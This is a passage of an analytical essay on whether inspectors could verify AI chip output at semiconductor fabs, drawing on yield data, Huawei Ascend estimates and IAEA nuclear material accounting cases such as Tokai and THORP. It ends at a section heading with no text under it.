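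Clustering also weakens evidence from samples. *The Impact of Clustered Defect Distributions in IC Fabrication* compared quality-control sampling plans designed for clustered defects with plans designed for Poisson ones, and found that they differed dramatically. Dies from the same lot tend to have similar defect levels, so an inspector learns less from 1,000 dies in one lot than from 1,000 spread over the month.

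The slowest variation in yield is often the largest. A new process starts with a poor yield, which improves over months or years as engineers find and fix the causes of failure. This period is known as the ramp. Leachman's survey followed it at five companies for the 350, 250 and 180-nanometre generations of the 1990s. The shortest time any participant took from the first wafer start to cut its yield loss to 50 per cent was 16 months for the 350-nanometre generation and 24 months for the 180-nanometre generation. Once production was under way, losses fell on average by 4 to 6.5 per cent a month, depending on the generation. For individual 180-nanometre products, the monthly improvement ranged from 2.1 to 12 per cent.

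These are old processes, and Leachman adjusted the figures to a die of only 0.5 cm², so they are a rough guide at best to a modern AI chip. If the example fab's 40 per cent loss shrank at those two extreme rates, after a year it would be 31 per cent at the slow rate and 9 per cent at the fast one, a difference of about 128,000 good dies a month. An inspector who accepted 60 per cent as a fair yield in January would have little idea what to accept in December. A yield that stopped improving would deserve questions, but it wouldn't prove that dies were being hidden, because yields level off in honest fabs too. The companies in Leachman's survey seemed unable to get losses below 10 per cent even on that small die.

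### When a die counts as good

The formulas so far treat a die as either working or broken, but a die without defects can still fail because its transistors switch too slowly, leak too much current or need too high a voltage. Engineers call these parametric failures. They depend on chosen limits, which a manufacturer can change. A die that is too slow for the most expensive product may still pass as a cheaper one, so manufacturers sort the dies from each wafer into grades, or bins. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, reported rumours of poor parametric yields on large dies at the Chinese foundry SMIC. Counting particles on the wafer would not detect such losses.

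Whether a faulty die passes also depends on how many spare blocks the design has. The full design of Nvidia's H100 has 144 identical processing blocks, but the fastest version on sale uses 132 of them and a slower one uses 114. The manufacturer switches off the rest. A die can therefore have up to 12 faulty blocks and still be sold as the fastest version, or up to 30 and be sold as the slower one.

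This raises the yield substantially. Suppose that half the area of the example die consists of such blocks and that the fab's 60 per cent yield counts only flawless dies. If the customer accepted up to 12 faulty blocks per die, only defects in the other half would matter, because in this model a die would almost never have more than 12. The yield would rise to the square root of 0.6, or 77 per cent, and the same wafers, with the same defects, would give almost 100,000 more chips a month. An inspector who put 77 per cent into the Poisson formula without knowing about the spare blocks would calculate only half the true defect density.

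A claimed yield therefore means little without its pass mark. A state could set a strict pass mark for its declared chips and keep the dies that miss it. Every entry in the test database would be true, because those dies failed the declared specification. Many of them could still train an AI model, though more slowly. To rule this out, the agreement would have to define a reject by what the die can still do.

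Manufacturers may have reasons to discard dies that pass. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors that had been through burn-in, which runs chips under stress to expose weak ones. Dies that passed the wafer test but came from areas with many failures failed early more often than dies from clean areas. The paper proposes sorting dies by how many of their neighbours failed. A cautious manufacturer could go further and discard the worst group, and an inspector who retested those dies would find that most of them worked.

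Tests also pass some bad dies, including a few of the 342,000 that pass at the example fab. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), a product's exact yield is hard to know because tests look for particular kinds of fault and miss others, and because the maker gets little data back once it has sold the chips.

### Losses in packaging

Dies that pass are packaged, and the finished assembly then goes through another functional test and a burn-in at extreme temperatures and voltages (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). The example fab loses 12,000 of its 342,000 good dies at this stage, a packaging yield of 96.5 per cent. That yield may be too high, since Epoch AI assumed only 80 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor with two large dies in one package. At 80 per cent, the example fab would lose 68,400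 dies.

More parts give an assembly more ways to fail. One bad connection in a package with two processor dies and eight memory stacks can ruin the whole package, including its good components. The size of the loss depends partly on when the manufacturer tests. Epoch AI calculated that about half of two-die stacks would work if dies yielded 70 per cent, but only about 1 per cent would at a yield of 12 per cent. Those figures come from multiplying the two dies' yields, which assumes that nobody tests the dies before joining them. Testing first avoids most of that loss and creates a record of how many good dies went into assembly, which an inspector could compare with the number of finished chips.

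High-bandwidth memory has yield problems of its own, since each stack contains many layers of memory dies. Citing Reuters, Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* in October 2026 that only 20 to 30 per cent of the HBM3E memory chips made by China's CXMT worked, against about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix. CXMT still planned to begin production within two months. When yields are low, a small misstatement can hide a larger share of output. Understating yield by one percentage point hides chips equal to 4 per cent of declared output at a yield of 25 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent at a yield of 70 per cent.

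### Published yields for advanced processes

Foundries seldom publish yields for particular products, so most public figures come from analysts and the trade press. Grunewald and Phenicie quote reports on the 3-nanometre processes that Samsung and TSMC brought into mass production in 2022, which were then the most advanced. Samsung's yield reportedly started at 10 to 20 per cent and TSMC's at 60 to 80 per cent. They add in a footnote that such figures normally refer to a standard test chip.

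If we assume the test chip measured 1 cm², a yield of 60 to 80 per cent would imply a yield of 2 to 17 per cent for an 8 cm² die under the Poisson model. Defect clustering would raise those figures, as would a year or two of improvement. But a reader who missed the footnote and took "60 to 80 per cent" as the yield of an AI processor could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Defect densities are easier to compare than yields because they don't depend on die size, but recent figures are even rarer. In Leachman's survey, processes between 130 and 350 nanometres had 0.06 to 1.44 random defects per square centimetre. The example fab would need to match the lowest of these densities to get its 60 per cent yield. At the highest, an 8 cm² die would almost never work. Epoch AI's assumption about the Huawei phone chip implies a density of 0.26.

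### The estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips

Informed outsiders can disagree widely about yield, as they do for Huawei's Ascend processors. SMIC makes these chips on less advanced machines than TSMC's, and export controls have given analysts in several countries a strong reason to find out what yield it achieves. The figures below were reported by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The last figure comes from Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

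| Who gave the figure | When | Product | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | September 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | DIGITIMES |
| Press reports | September 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | DIGITIMES |
| DIGITIMES | February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Double the earlier figure, with a target of 60% | DIGITIMES |
| Vijay Rakesh, Mizuho Securities | May 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 30% | TechNode |
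| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Wccftech |
| Fedasiuk and Torres | April 2026 | SMIC's 5 nm process | As low as 20% | AEI |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the 910B yielded 50 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025, SMIC got much worse at making it. Yet DIGITIMES reported that the yield of the 910C, which consists of two 910B dies, rose from 20 to 40 per cent over a similar period. Wccftech also relayed one online tipster's claim that the 5-nanometre process yielded 60 to 70 per cent, and another tipster's view that the first had made it up.

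The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. If die yield is 50 per cent, two untested dies packaged together would both work 25 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent packaging yield would lower that to 20 per cent. The two figures from September 2024 could therefore describe the same production, with one counting dies and the other finished packages. This is a guess, since none of the reports defines yield.

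A yield figure for the 910C may not be a figure for SMIC, because Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies made by TSMC inside the chip. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls and was still using them. They called SMIC's yields poor, but the yields in their forecasts are their own conservative assumptions.

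Estimates of output have varied just as much. For 2025, TechNode reported Mizuho's forecast of 700,000 Ascend chips, while Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated 805,000 and rejected a reported figure of 200,000. Even an accurate shipment figure would not be enough to calculate SMIC's yield. The same analysts expected SMIC to make more dies than Huawei had memory for, so some good dies would be stored and never become chips. Large stocks of unpackaged dies are evidently normal in this business, so an inspector who found such a stock would still have to establish where it came from.

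Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million dies. If each were the size of a 910C die, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 6.65 cm², about 80 would fit on a wafer. To meet the target, SMIC would have to finish 100,000 wafers at a yield of 20 per cent, but only 40,000 at 50 per cent. Someone who knew that SMIC had finished 100,000 wafers, but not the yield, could put its output at either 1.6 million working dies or 4 million.

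An inspector at a declared fab would know more than these analysts, including the number of wafers and the size of the die, but last year's yield might not help much in estimating this year's. Huawei, for example, cut the size of each processor die to about 4 cm² for the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks it did to improve the yield. Under the Poisson model, a defect density that gave a 20 per cent yield on the old die would give 38 per cent on the new one, and a density that gave 50 per cent would give 66. A fab that made this change could report a much higher yield and still be hiding working dies, even if its process were no cleaner.

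## How nuclear inspectors treat material unaccounted for

Plants that process plutonium also lose material that nobody can count exactly. Some sticks to pipes, some settles in filters, and some leaves with the waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Since the 1970s it has had formal methods for deciding when a shortage is too large for measurement error to explain.

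### The material balance

The inspector first draws a boundary around all or part of a plant, known as a material balance area. At the start and end of a period, usually a year, the operator measures everything inside it. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that the books say should remain at the end, less the amount that the operator finds:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

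A positive MUF is a shortage and a negative one is an apparent gain.

Japan's Rokkasho plant extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. According to CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, the part of the plant that purifies and stores plutonium began 2007 with 737 kilograms. It separated another 1,880 kilograms during the year and shipped none. It wrote off 1.3 kilograms as stored waste, 2.7 as radioactive decay and 0.2 as discards. That should have left about 2,613 kilograms at the end of the year, and the plant reported 2,612. The published table rounds the stocks to whole kilograms and gives the MUF as 1.3.

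The meaning of a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the kind of plant. The 2022 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary distinguishes item facilities from bulk-handling facilities. Item facilities, such as most reactors, keep all their material in identifiable units that nobody opens. Inspectors count the units, check their identities and measure some of them in case someone has substituted dummies. MUF at these facilities should be zero, and any other result means something has gone wrong, if only in the bookkeeping. Bulk-handling facilities process liquids, gases and powders, so their MUF is rarely zero even when everyone is honest.

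The IAEA also classes large numbers of small units, such as fuel pellets, as bulk material if they are not individually identified for accounting. By that definition, a crate of unnumbered rejected dies would be bulk material, while finished chips with serial numbers would be items.

The equation works only if somebody measures each term separately. If an operator calculates the waste by subtracting the product from the feed, the MUF will be zero however much has gone missing.

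A dishonest operator can hide a theft in several ways. It can keep truthful books and hope that measurement error will explain the shortage, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). It can claim that the material is still there, in which case an inspector has to remeasure the containers to discover the lie. Or it can invent a loss. If an operator removes 8 kilograms of plutonium and records an extra 8 kilograms of measured discards, the expected inventory also falls by 8 kilograms, so the MUF doesn't change. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" when nobody has verified them. A fab could hide chips in the same way by recording good ones as rejects.

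Such entries can be larger than the MUF. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* shows that a reprocessing plant moved 5.9 kilograms of plutonium into stored waste that year and took 4.3 kilograms back out, while its MUF was 1.0 kilogram.

### How measurement errors combine

Every term in the balance has its own measurement error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the MUF, known as sigma-MUF, is

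σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing))

The figures below are assumptions for an imaginary plant that processes about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year.

| Term | Amount | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 200 kg | 2 kg |
| Additions | 7,500 kg | 60 kg |
| Removals | 7,450 kg | 45 kg |
| Closing inventory | 240 kg | 2 kg |

The MUF is 200 + 7,500 − 7,450 − 240, or 10 kilograms. Sigma-MUF is √(4 + 3,600 + 2,025 + 4), or about 75 kilograms. That is less than the 109 kilograms the four errors add up to, because they are unlikely to all shift the MUF in the same direction. Almost all of sigma-MUF comes from measuring the material flowing through the plant, so measuring the two inventories perfectly would barely reduce it. Ten kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, but a shortage of that size is less than a seventh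 of sigma-MUF, so an inspector could not tell it from an ordinary measurement error.

The imaginary plant's sigma-MUF is 1 per cent of its throughput, which is what the IAEA expects of a plutonium reprocessing plant. The expected figure is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment plants, 4 per cent for scrap stores and 25 per cent for waste stores. Nuclear accounts are therefore least accurate for scrap and waste, so a dishonest operator has the most room to lie about them.

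A plant making hundreds of careful measurements a year can't do better than 1 per cent because some measurement errors don't cancel out. Suppose the 7,500 kilograms arrive in 300 batches of 25 kilograms, and the operator measures each batch with an error of 1 per cent, or 0.25 kilograms. If the errors are random, high and low readings partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √300, or about 4 kilograms. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent high every time, the errors add up to 75 kilograms.

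The IAEA calls this repeated error systematic, and more measurements with the same instrument don't reduce it. The operator can measure a standard of known composition and correct for the difference, but some unknown bias remains. If the same biased instrument measured material entering and leaving the plant, most of the error would cancel when outputs are subtracted from inputs, and the formula for sigma-MUF would need an extra term to account for the cancellation. Reprocessing plants can't rely on this, because they receive plutonium in dissolved spent fuel and send it out purified, and the two forms need different measurements. A wrong estimate of a fab's average yield is also a systematic error.

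### Setting the alarm

An inspector needs a threshold above which a shortage counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more thefts but also causes more false alarms at plants where nothing was taken. The usual calculation assumes that the MUF follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), centred on zero if nothing is missing and on *L* if the operator has removed an amount *L*.

Let α be the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a theft. For each of them, a table of the normal distribution gives the number of standard deviations, *z*, that a result exceeds with that probability. The threshold *T* must be far enough above zero that an honest plant seldom reaches it:

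*T* = *z*(α) × σ(MUF)

The theft must also be large enough that the MUF seldom falls below *T*:

*L* − *T* = *z*(β) × σ(MUF)

Adding the two equations gives the smallest loss that the inspector can reliably detect:

*L* = (*z*(α) + *z*(β)) × σ(MUF)

With both chances at 5 per cent, each *z* is 1.645 and *L* is 3.29 times sigma-MUF. For the imaginary plant, with a sigma-MUF of 75 kilograms, different choices give these results:

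| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the loss | Alarm threshold | Loss detected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 123 kg | 247 kg |
| 1% | 5% | 174 kg | 298 kg |
| 20% | 5% | 63 kg | 186 kg |
| 5% | 50% | 123 kg | 123 kg |

The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate low, at around 1 per cent, to limit the number of shortages it has to investigate. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued for tolerating more false alarms, noting that airline passengers had accepted far more sensitive security checks after the attacks of September 2001. The table suggests that tolerating more false alarms would help only a little at a large plant. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 per cent reduces the detectable loss by a quarter, to 186 kilograms, which is still enough for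 many bombs.

A small theft hardly changes the chance of an alarm. If someone removed 8 kilograms from the imaginary plant, the chance of an alarm at the 123-kilogram threshold would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent with no theft. A MUF below the threshold is therefore very weak evidence that no theft of that size has occurred.

### How much is significant, and how soon

Inspectors' detection goals are separate from what a plant's measurements can detect. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets the objective as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA has since put numbers on both quoted terms.

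A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. It differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction, because it allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and shaping.

Timeliness depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA's estimates assume the state has already built and tested the facilities it needs and made the non-nuclear parts. The table compares those estimates with the detection goals that Lyman reported in 2005.

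| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

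For separated plutonium, even a detection made on time could come after the state had finished the components. The IAEA may also allow more time for detection where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Its definition of detection time has become less strict. An earlier version, quoted in NPEC's *Unsafeguardable*, defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The 2022 glossary defines it as an estimate of the time available, used to plan how often to inspect.

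The significant quantity of plutonium is eight kilograms at every plant, because it is based on the amount needed to make a bomb. At a plant that handles 80 kilograms a year, that is a tenth of the throughput, and an inspector would almost certainly notice if it went missing. At a plant that handles 7,500 kilograms a year, it is about 0.1 per cent.

### Miller's argument and the reply

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this mismatch to argue that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants. According to Lyman, Miller applied the 1 per cent error that the IAEA considered normal to the Rokkasho plant, which was planned to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Multiplying the resulting error by 3.29 gave a minimum detectable loss of 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than 30 significant quantities.

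An inspector would question a shortage of about 123 kilograms or more. A theft would have to be 246 kilograms to cause a shortage that large 95 times out of 100.

Miller's conclusion depends on treating the detection goals as a standard that safeguards have to meet. Miller thought this reasonable, partly because weak international standards would encourage weak national ones, and insiders might then steal plutonium for terrorists. The IAEA used a looser standard for a time, based on what the instruments at a given plant could detect. According to Lyman, it had apparently dropped this standard by 1991, a change that could be seen either as tightening the rules or as hiding an embarrassing number. The arithmetic isn't in dispute, and the IAEA acknowledges in its own glossary that the chance of detecting a diversion into MUF is low when a plant's throughput is very large.

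Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms at the same error rates would require sigma-MUF to fall to 2.4 kilograms, or about 0.03 per cent of throughput, roughly one-thirtieth of the error the IAEA expects. Lyman saw little progress because the expected error was still 1 per cent in 2001, and the 2022 glossary gives the same figure. But the IAEA set these values in the 1970s as a level that plants could achieve in normal operation, so the unchanged table is weak evidence of how accurate the best modern plants are. Even so, only an extraordinary improvement in measurement would overturn Miller's conclusion.

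Inspectors could also close the balance more often. In an average week the plant would handle about 144 kilograms of plutonium, so the detection threshold, 3.29 times 1 per cent of that, would be less than 5 kilograms. Miller accepted that weekly balances could catch someone who took 8 kilograms at once. But Lyman points out that cleaning out a large plant, measuring everything and resolving the discrepancies takes about a week. Operators therefore have to estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs, a method called near-real-time accountancy, and those estimates have their own errors. Someone could also take 150 grams a week, far below the weekly threshold, and have nearly 8 kilograms after a year.

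The main reply to Miller is that the IAEA has never relied on accounting alone. Under the 1972 agreement, accounting is a measure of "fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as important complements. Containment means the walls, tanks and seals that keep material in place, and surveillance means the cameras and other instruments that detect movement. An operator who wants to hide 8 kilograms in the measurement error still has to get it out of the building. A camera on a door works equally well at large and small plants, and its evidence doesn't depend on the error in the balance.

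This reply holds as long as inspectors know every way out and their equipment keeps working. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, they may have to remeasure the material behind it, and Miller's problem returns. The team that designed the Rokkasho safeguards called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Lyman's more political objection is that such a system would probably fail with a hostile state, which is the case that matters most. The IAEA also shares a laboratory at the site with the operator, which creates opportunities for tampering. Containment would be even harder at a fab because silicon dies, unlike plutonium, don't give off radiation that a detector at a door can pick up.

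### Missing uranium at NUMEC

The best-known suspected theft predates the 1972 agreement. NUMEC, a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, made nuclear fuel from highly enriched uranium supplied by the US government. In the mid-1960s the government found that the company could not account for an amount large enough to make several bombs. The company blamed ordinary process losses, such as uranium left in waste and on equipment. Others suspected that someone had sent the missing uranium to Israel.

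The balance showed a shortage but not which explanation for it was right. Determining that would have required good measurements of the uranium in the waste when it left the plant. Several US agencies investigated over the following decades without publicly settling the question. Published figures for the loss vary widely, partly because they cover different years and make different allowances for uranium left in the buildings and the waste.

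### Plutonium discrepancies at Tokai

Two plants at Tokai in Japan had large discrepancies that inspectors later traced at least in part. One made reactor fuel from plutonium powder, which workers handled in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. Inspectors call such material hold-up. The operator built a system with the American laboratory at Los Alamos to measure the plutonium through the walls of the boxes, but according to Lyman the system's overall uncertainty was about 15 per cent.

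By 1994 the plutonium unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) put it at 70 kilograms, enough for nine bombs, and reported that the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, wanted the plant closed. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials had confirmed the plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes.

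They were probably right, but their measurements couldn't prove it. A 15 per cent error on 69 kilograms is about 10 kilograms, so even if the dust appeared to explain the whole shortage, a significant quantity could still have been missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the boxes and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public, then shut the plant and spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing glove boxes. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. Recovering the material removed most of the doubt that had remained after six years of accounting.

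Tokai also had plutonium in stored fuel scrap, 100 to 150 kilograms of it according to mid-1990s press reports cited by Lyman. Much of the scrap contained moisture and other impurities that interfered with the instruments, so measurements of the worst of it had errors of 10 to 50 per cent. Even a 10 per cent error on 150 kilograms is 15 kilograms, which means the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 49 kilograms, or six significant quantities. The IAEA asked the operator to purify the scrap so that it could take representative samples, but the two reached a formal agreement only in 1998.

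The other plant reprocessed spent fuel, and its discrepancy was larger. By September 2002 it had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the reactors had reported sending it since 1977. This gap between what a sender reports and what the recipient measures is called a shipper-receiver difference, and is distinct from MUF. The reactor operators had calculated the fuel's plutonium content from its use in the reactor rather than measuring it, so some of the missing plutonium may never have existed. An inspector who compared a fab's output with a yield model's prediction would face the same uncertainty.

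The IAEA had found part of the answer years earlier. It agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the plant's tanks of liquid waste, and by 1998 the samples showed that the operator's declarations were wrong, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Japan made the 206-kilogram figure public in January 2003 and revised it that April. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the report of Japan's science ministry, divided it as follows:

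| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stuck to discarded pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Decayed before the plant measured it | 29 kg |
| Entered the liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. But according to the ministry's breakdown, more than half of the 206 kilograms was real plutonium that had gone into waste. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts so precisely, because plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is hard to measure.

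The remaining 59 kilograms was about 0.9 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had processed, which the ministry considered consistent with errors in the measurements and calculations. That is reasonable, but an error that large could also hide the theft of seven significant quantities. To rule out a diversion, the ministry therefore had to cite containment and surveillance, inspections, checks on the plant's design, and the IAEA's wider access to look for undeclared activities. The IAEA also said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. At Tokai, as in the reply to Miller, the accounts narrowed the discrepancy and other safeguards supported the conclusion that it was innocent. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

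### The leak at THORP

A leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, was close to a test of the method, because investigators eventually learned both the size and the cause of the loss. In 2004, a pipe began to leak where it fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, which the operator used to measure incoming material. By the time anyone confirmed the leak, some 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities of plutonium.

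The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), had good reason to expect an earlier warning. In 2001 its staff and officials of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational. In February 2005, while the leak was continuing, an audit reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kilograms for Sellafield. BNFL said this didn't mean any material had left its plants, and called THORP's statistical methods the most advanced in the world.

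The accounts produced the first clear sign of trouble. Several of the plant's safety indicators were faulty and had given no effective warning. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, BNFL's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper-receiver difference. But by then the plant had lost an average of about 24 kilograms of plutonium a month, three times the amount inspectors aim to detect within one month. Staff couldn't tell from the discrepancy whether the cause was a leak, a theft or a bad measurement, and they took another month to confirm that the pipe had failed.

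BNFL's review of the accident then said that the accounting system was designed to draw up overall balances, not to track material in near real time. Lyman found this baffling, given the claims made in 2001. Euratom had access to the plant's process data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had noticed the loss any sooner.

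## How many undeclared chips would matter

Nuclear inspectors could compare the discrepancies at Tokai and THORP with a fixed amount, the 8 kilograms of plutonium that might make a bomb. AI chips have no agreed equivalent. Published proposals contain several numbers that might serve, but they range from 16 chips to several hundred thousand.

Since some chips are much faster than others, most of these proposals count chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5.

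### Candidate amounts

The smallest number comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit wasn't meant as a detection goal, but it suggests a floor for one, because an inspector has little reason to search for a quantity that anyone could own without being monitored.

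Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden facilities of between 100 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They ask how small a facility can get before inspectors can no longer find it, but they don't say which size is dangerous. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. At the same power per chip, a facility with 100 H100-equivalents would draw only 100 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial building.

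They argue that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, provided that they track every new chip afterwards. A fab that hid working dies among its rejects would break that condition by adding to the hidden stock after the search had ended. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is useful to an inspector at a fab because a state that put more than that in one building would risk detection from overhead. If the state had fewer chips, or spread them across several smaller sites, inspectors might be able to detect them only through the fab's accounts.

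In January 2025 the US government also set a number, though for a different purpose. It capped many countries' imports of AI chips at 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The government has since rescinded the rule, according to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). A government might also tolerate 50,000 chips in data centres it knows about but object to the same number in unknown locations.

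### From a training limit to chips and months

The draft treaty also limits the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as an addition or a multiplication). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Converting such a limit into a number of chips takes four steps.

The first step is to find the speed of one chip. Dividing the American cap of 790 million units by 50,000 H100s gives 15,800 units per chip. Dividing that by 8, for calculations on 8-bit numbers, gives 1,975 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

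The second step is to lower that figure, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers when they estimate the cost of training runs. On that assumption, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

Next, divide the training limit by the useful speed:

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁹ chip-seconds

The last step is to divide the run's 10⁹ H100-seconds by the time available. A 30-day month has 2.592 million seconds, so finishing the run in a month would take about 386 H100s. Finishing it in a year would take about 32.

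| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a month | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 4 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the ban) | 386 | 32 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (roughly DeepSeek-R1) | 1,500 | 130 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (100 times the ban) | 39,000 | 3,200 |

The draft's cluster rule allows sixteen H100s, which would take about two years to reach the ban but would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week. Someone could therefore break the monitoring rule with a permitted cluster.

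The result also depends on the assumed efficiency. If the developer used 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, and achieved only 35 per cent utilisation, the banned run would need about 1,100 H100s for a month. Even that is only a third of 1 per cent of the 330,000 chips the example fab declares each month, if each matches an H100.

A state with enough chips to break the treaty doesn't necessarily have enough to threaten anyone. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they chose low limits because a limit set too high could be disastrous. Developers have already released models that used more training than the proposed ban would allow, including DeepSeek-R1, so one secret run of that size with today's methods would probably give a state little that it couldn't download. An inspector who aimed to detect 386 missing chips would mainly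 be guarding against the first step in a longer violation.

### Plan A's missing 1.5 per cent

Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would tolerate far more hidden chips. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China would slow AI development together and put all AI chips in data centres that both countries can inspect. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the project, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

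The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving unambiguous evidence. A loss of 1.5 per cent is therefore just above the pessimistic end of that range.

The number also depends on whose chips the percentage refers to. Alexander applies it in one place to all existing chips and in another to China's. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had roughly 2 million. On those figures, 1.5 per cent would be 330,000 H100-equivalents if it refers to the world's stock and 30,000 if it refers to China's. The supplement's wording supports the larger number.

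A loss that big may be acceptable because, according to Alexander, the group calculates that a hidden project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitored companies would have vastly more computing power. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million.

That reasoning is weaker if good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public, so a hidden project could read it. Its plan is meant to limit this advantage by holding back new algorithms and relying more on additional chips, which a hidden project can't get from published research.

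The reasoning also wouldn't apply to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which aims to stop AI progress altogether. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be a minor competitor to monitored companies with millions, but it might be the most advanced AI project in the world if everyone else had stopped. The number of hidden chips an agreement can tolerate therefore depends partly on how much AI development it allows everyone else.

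### Whether a count within 5 per cent is enough

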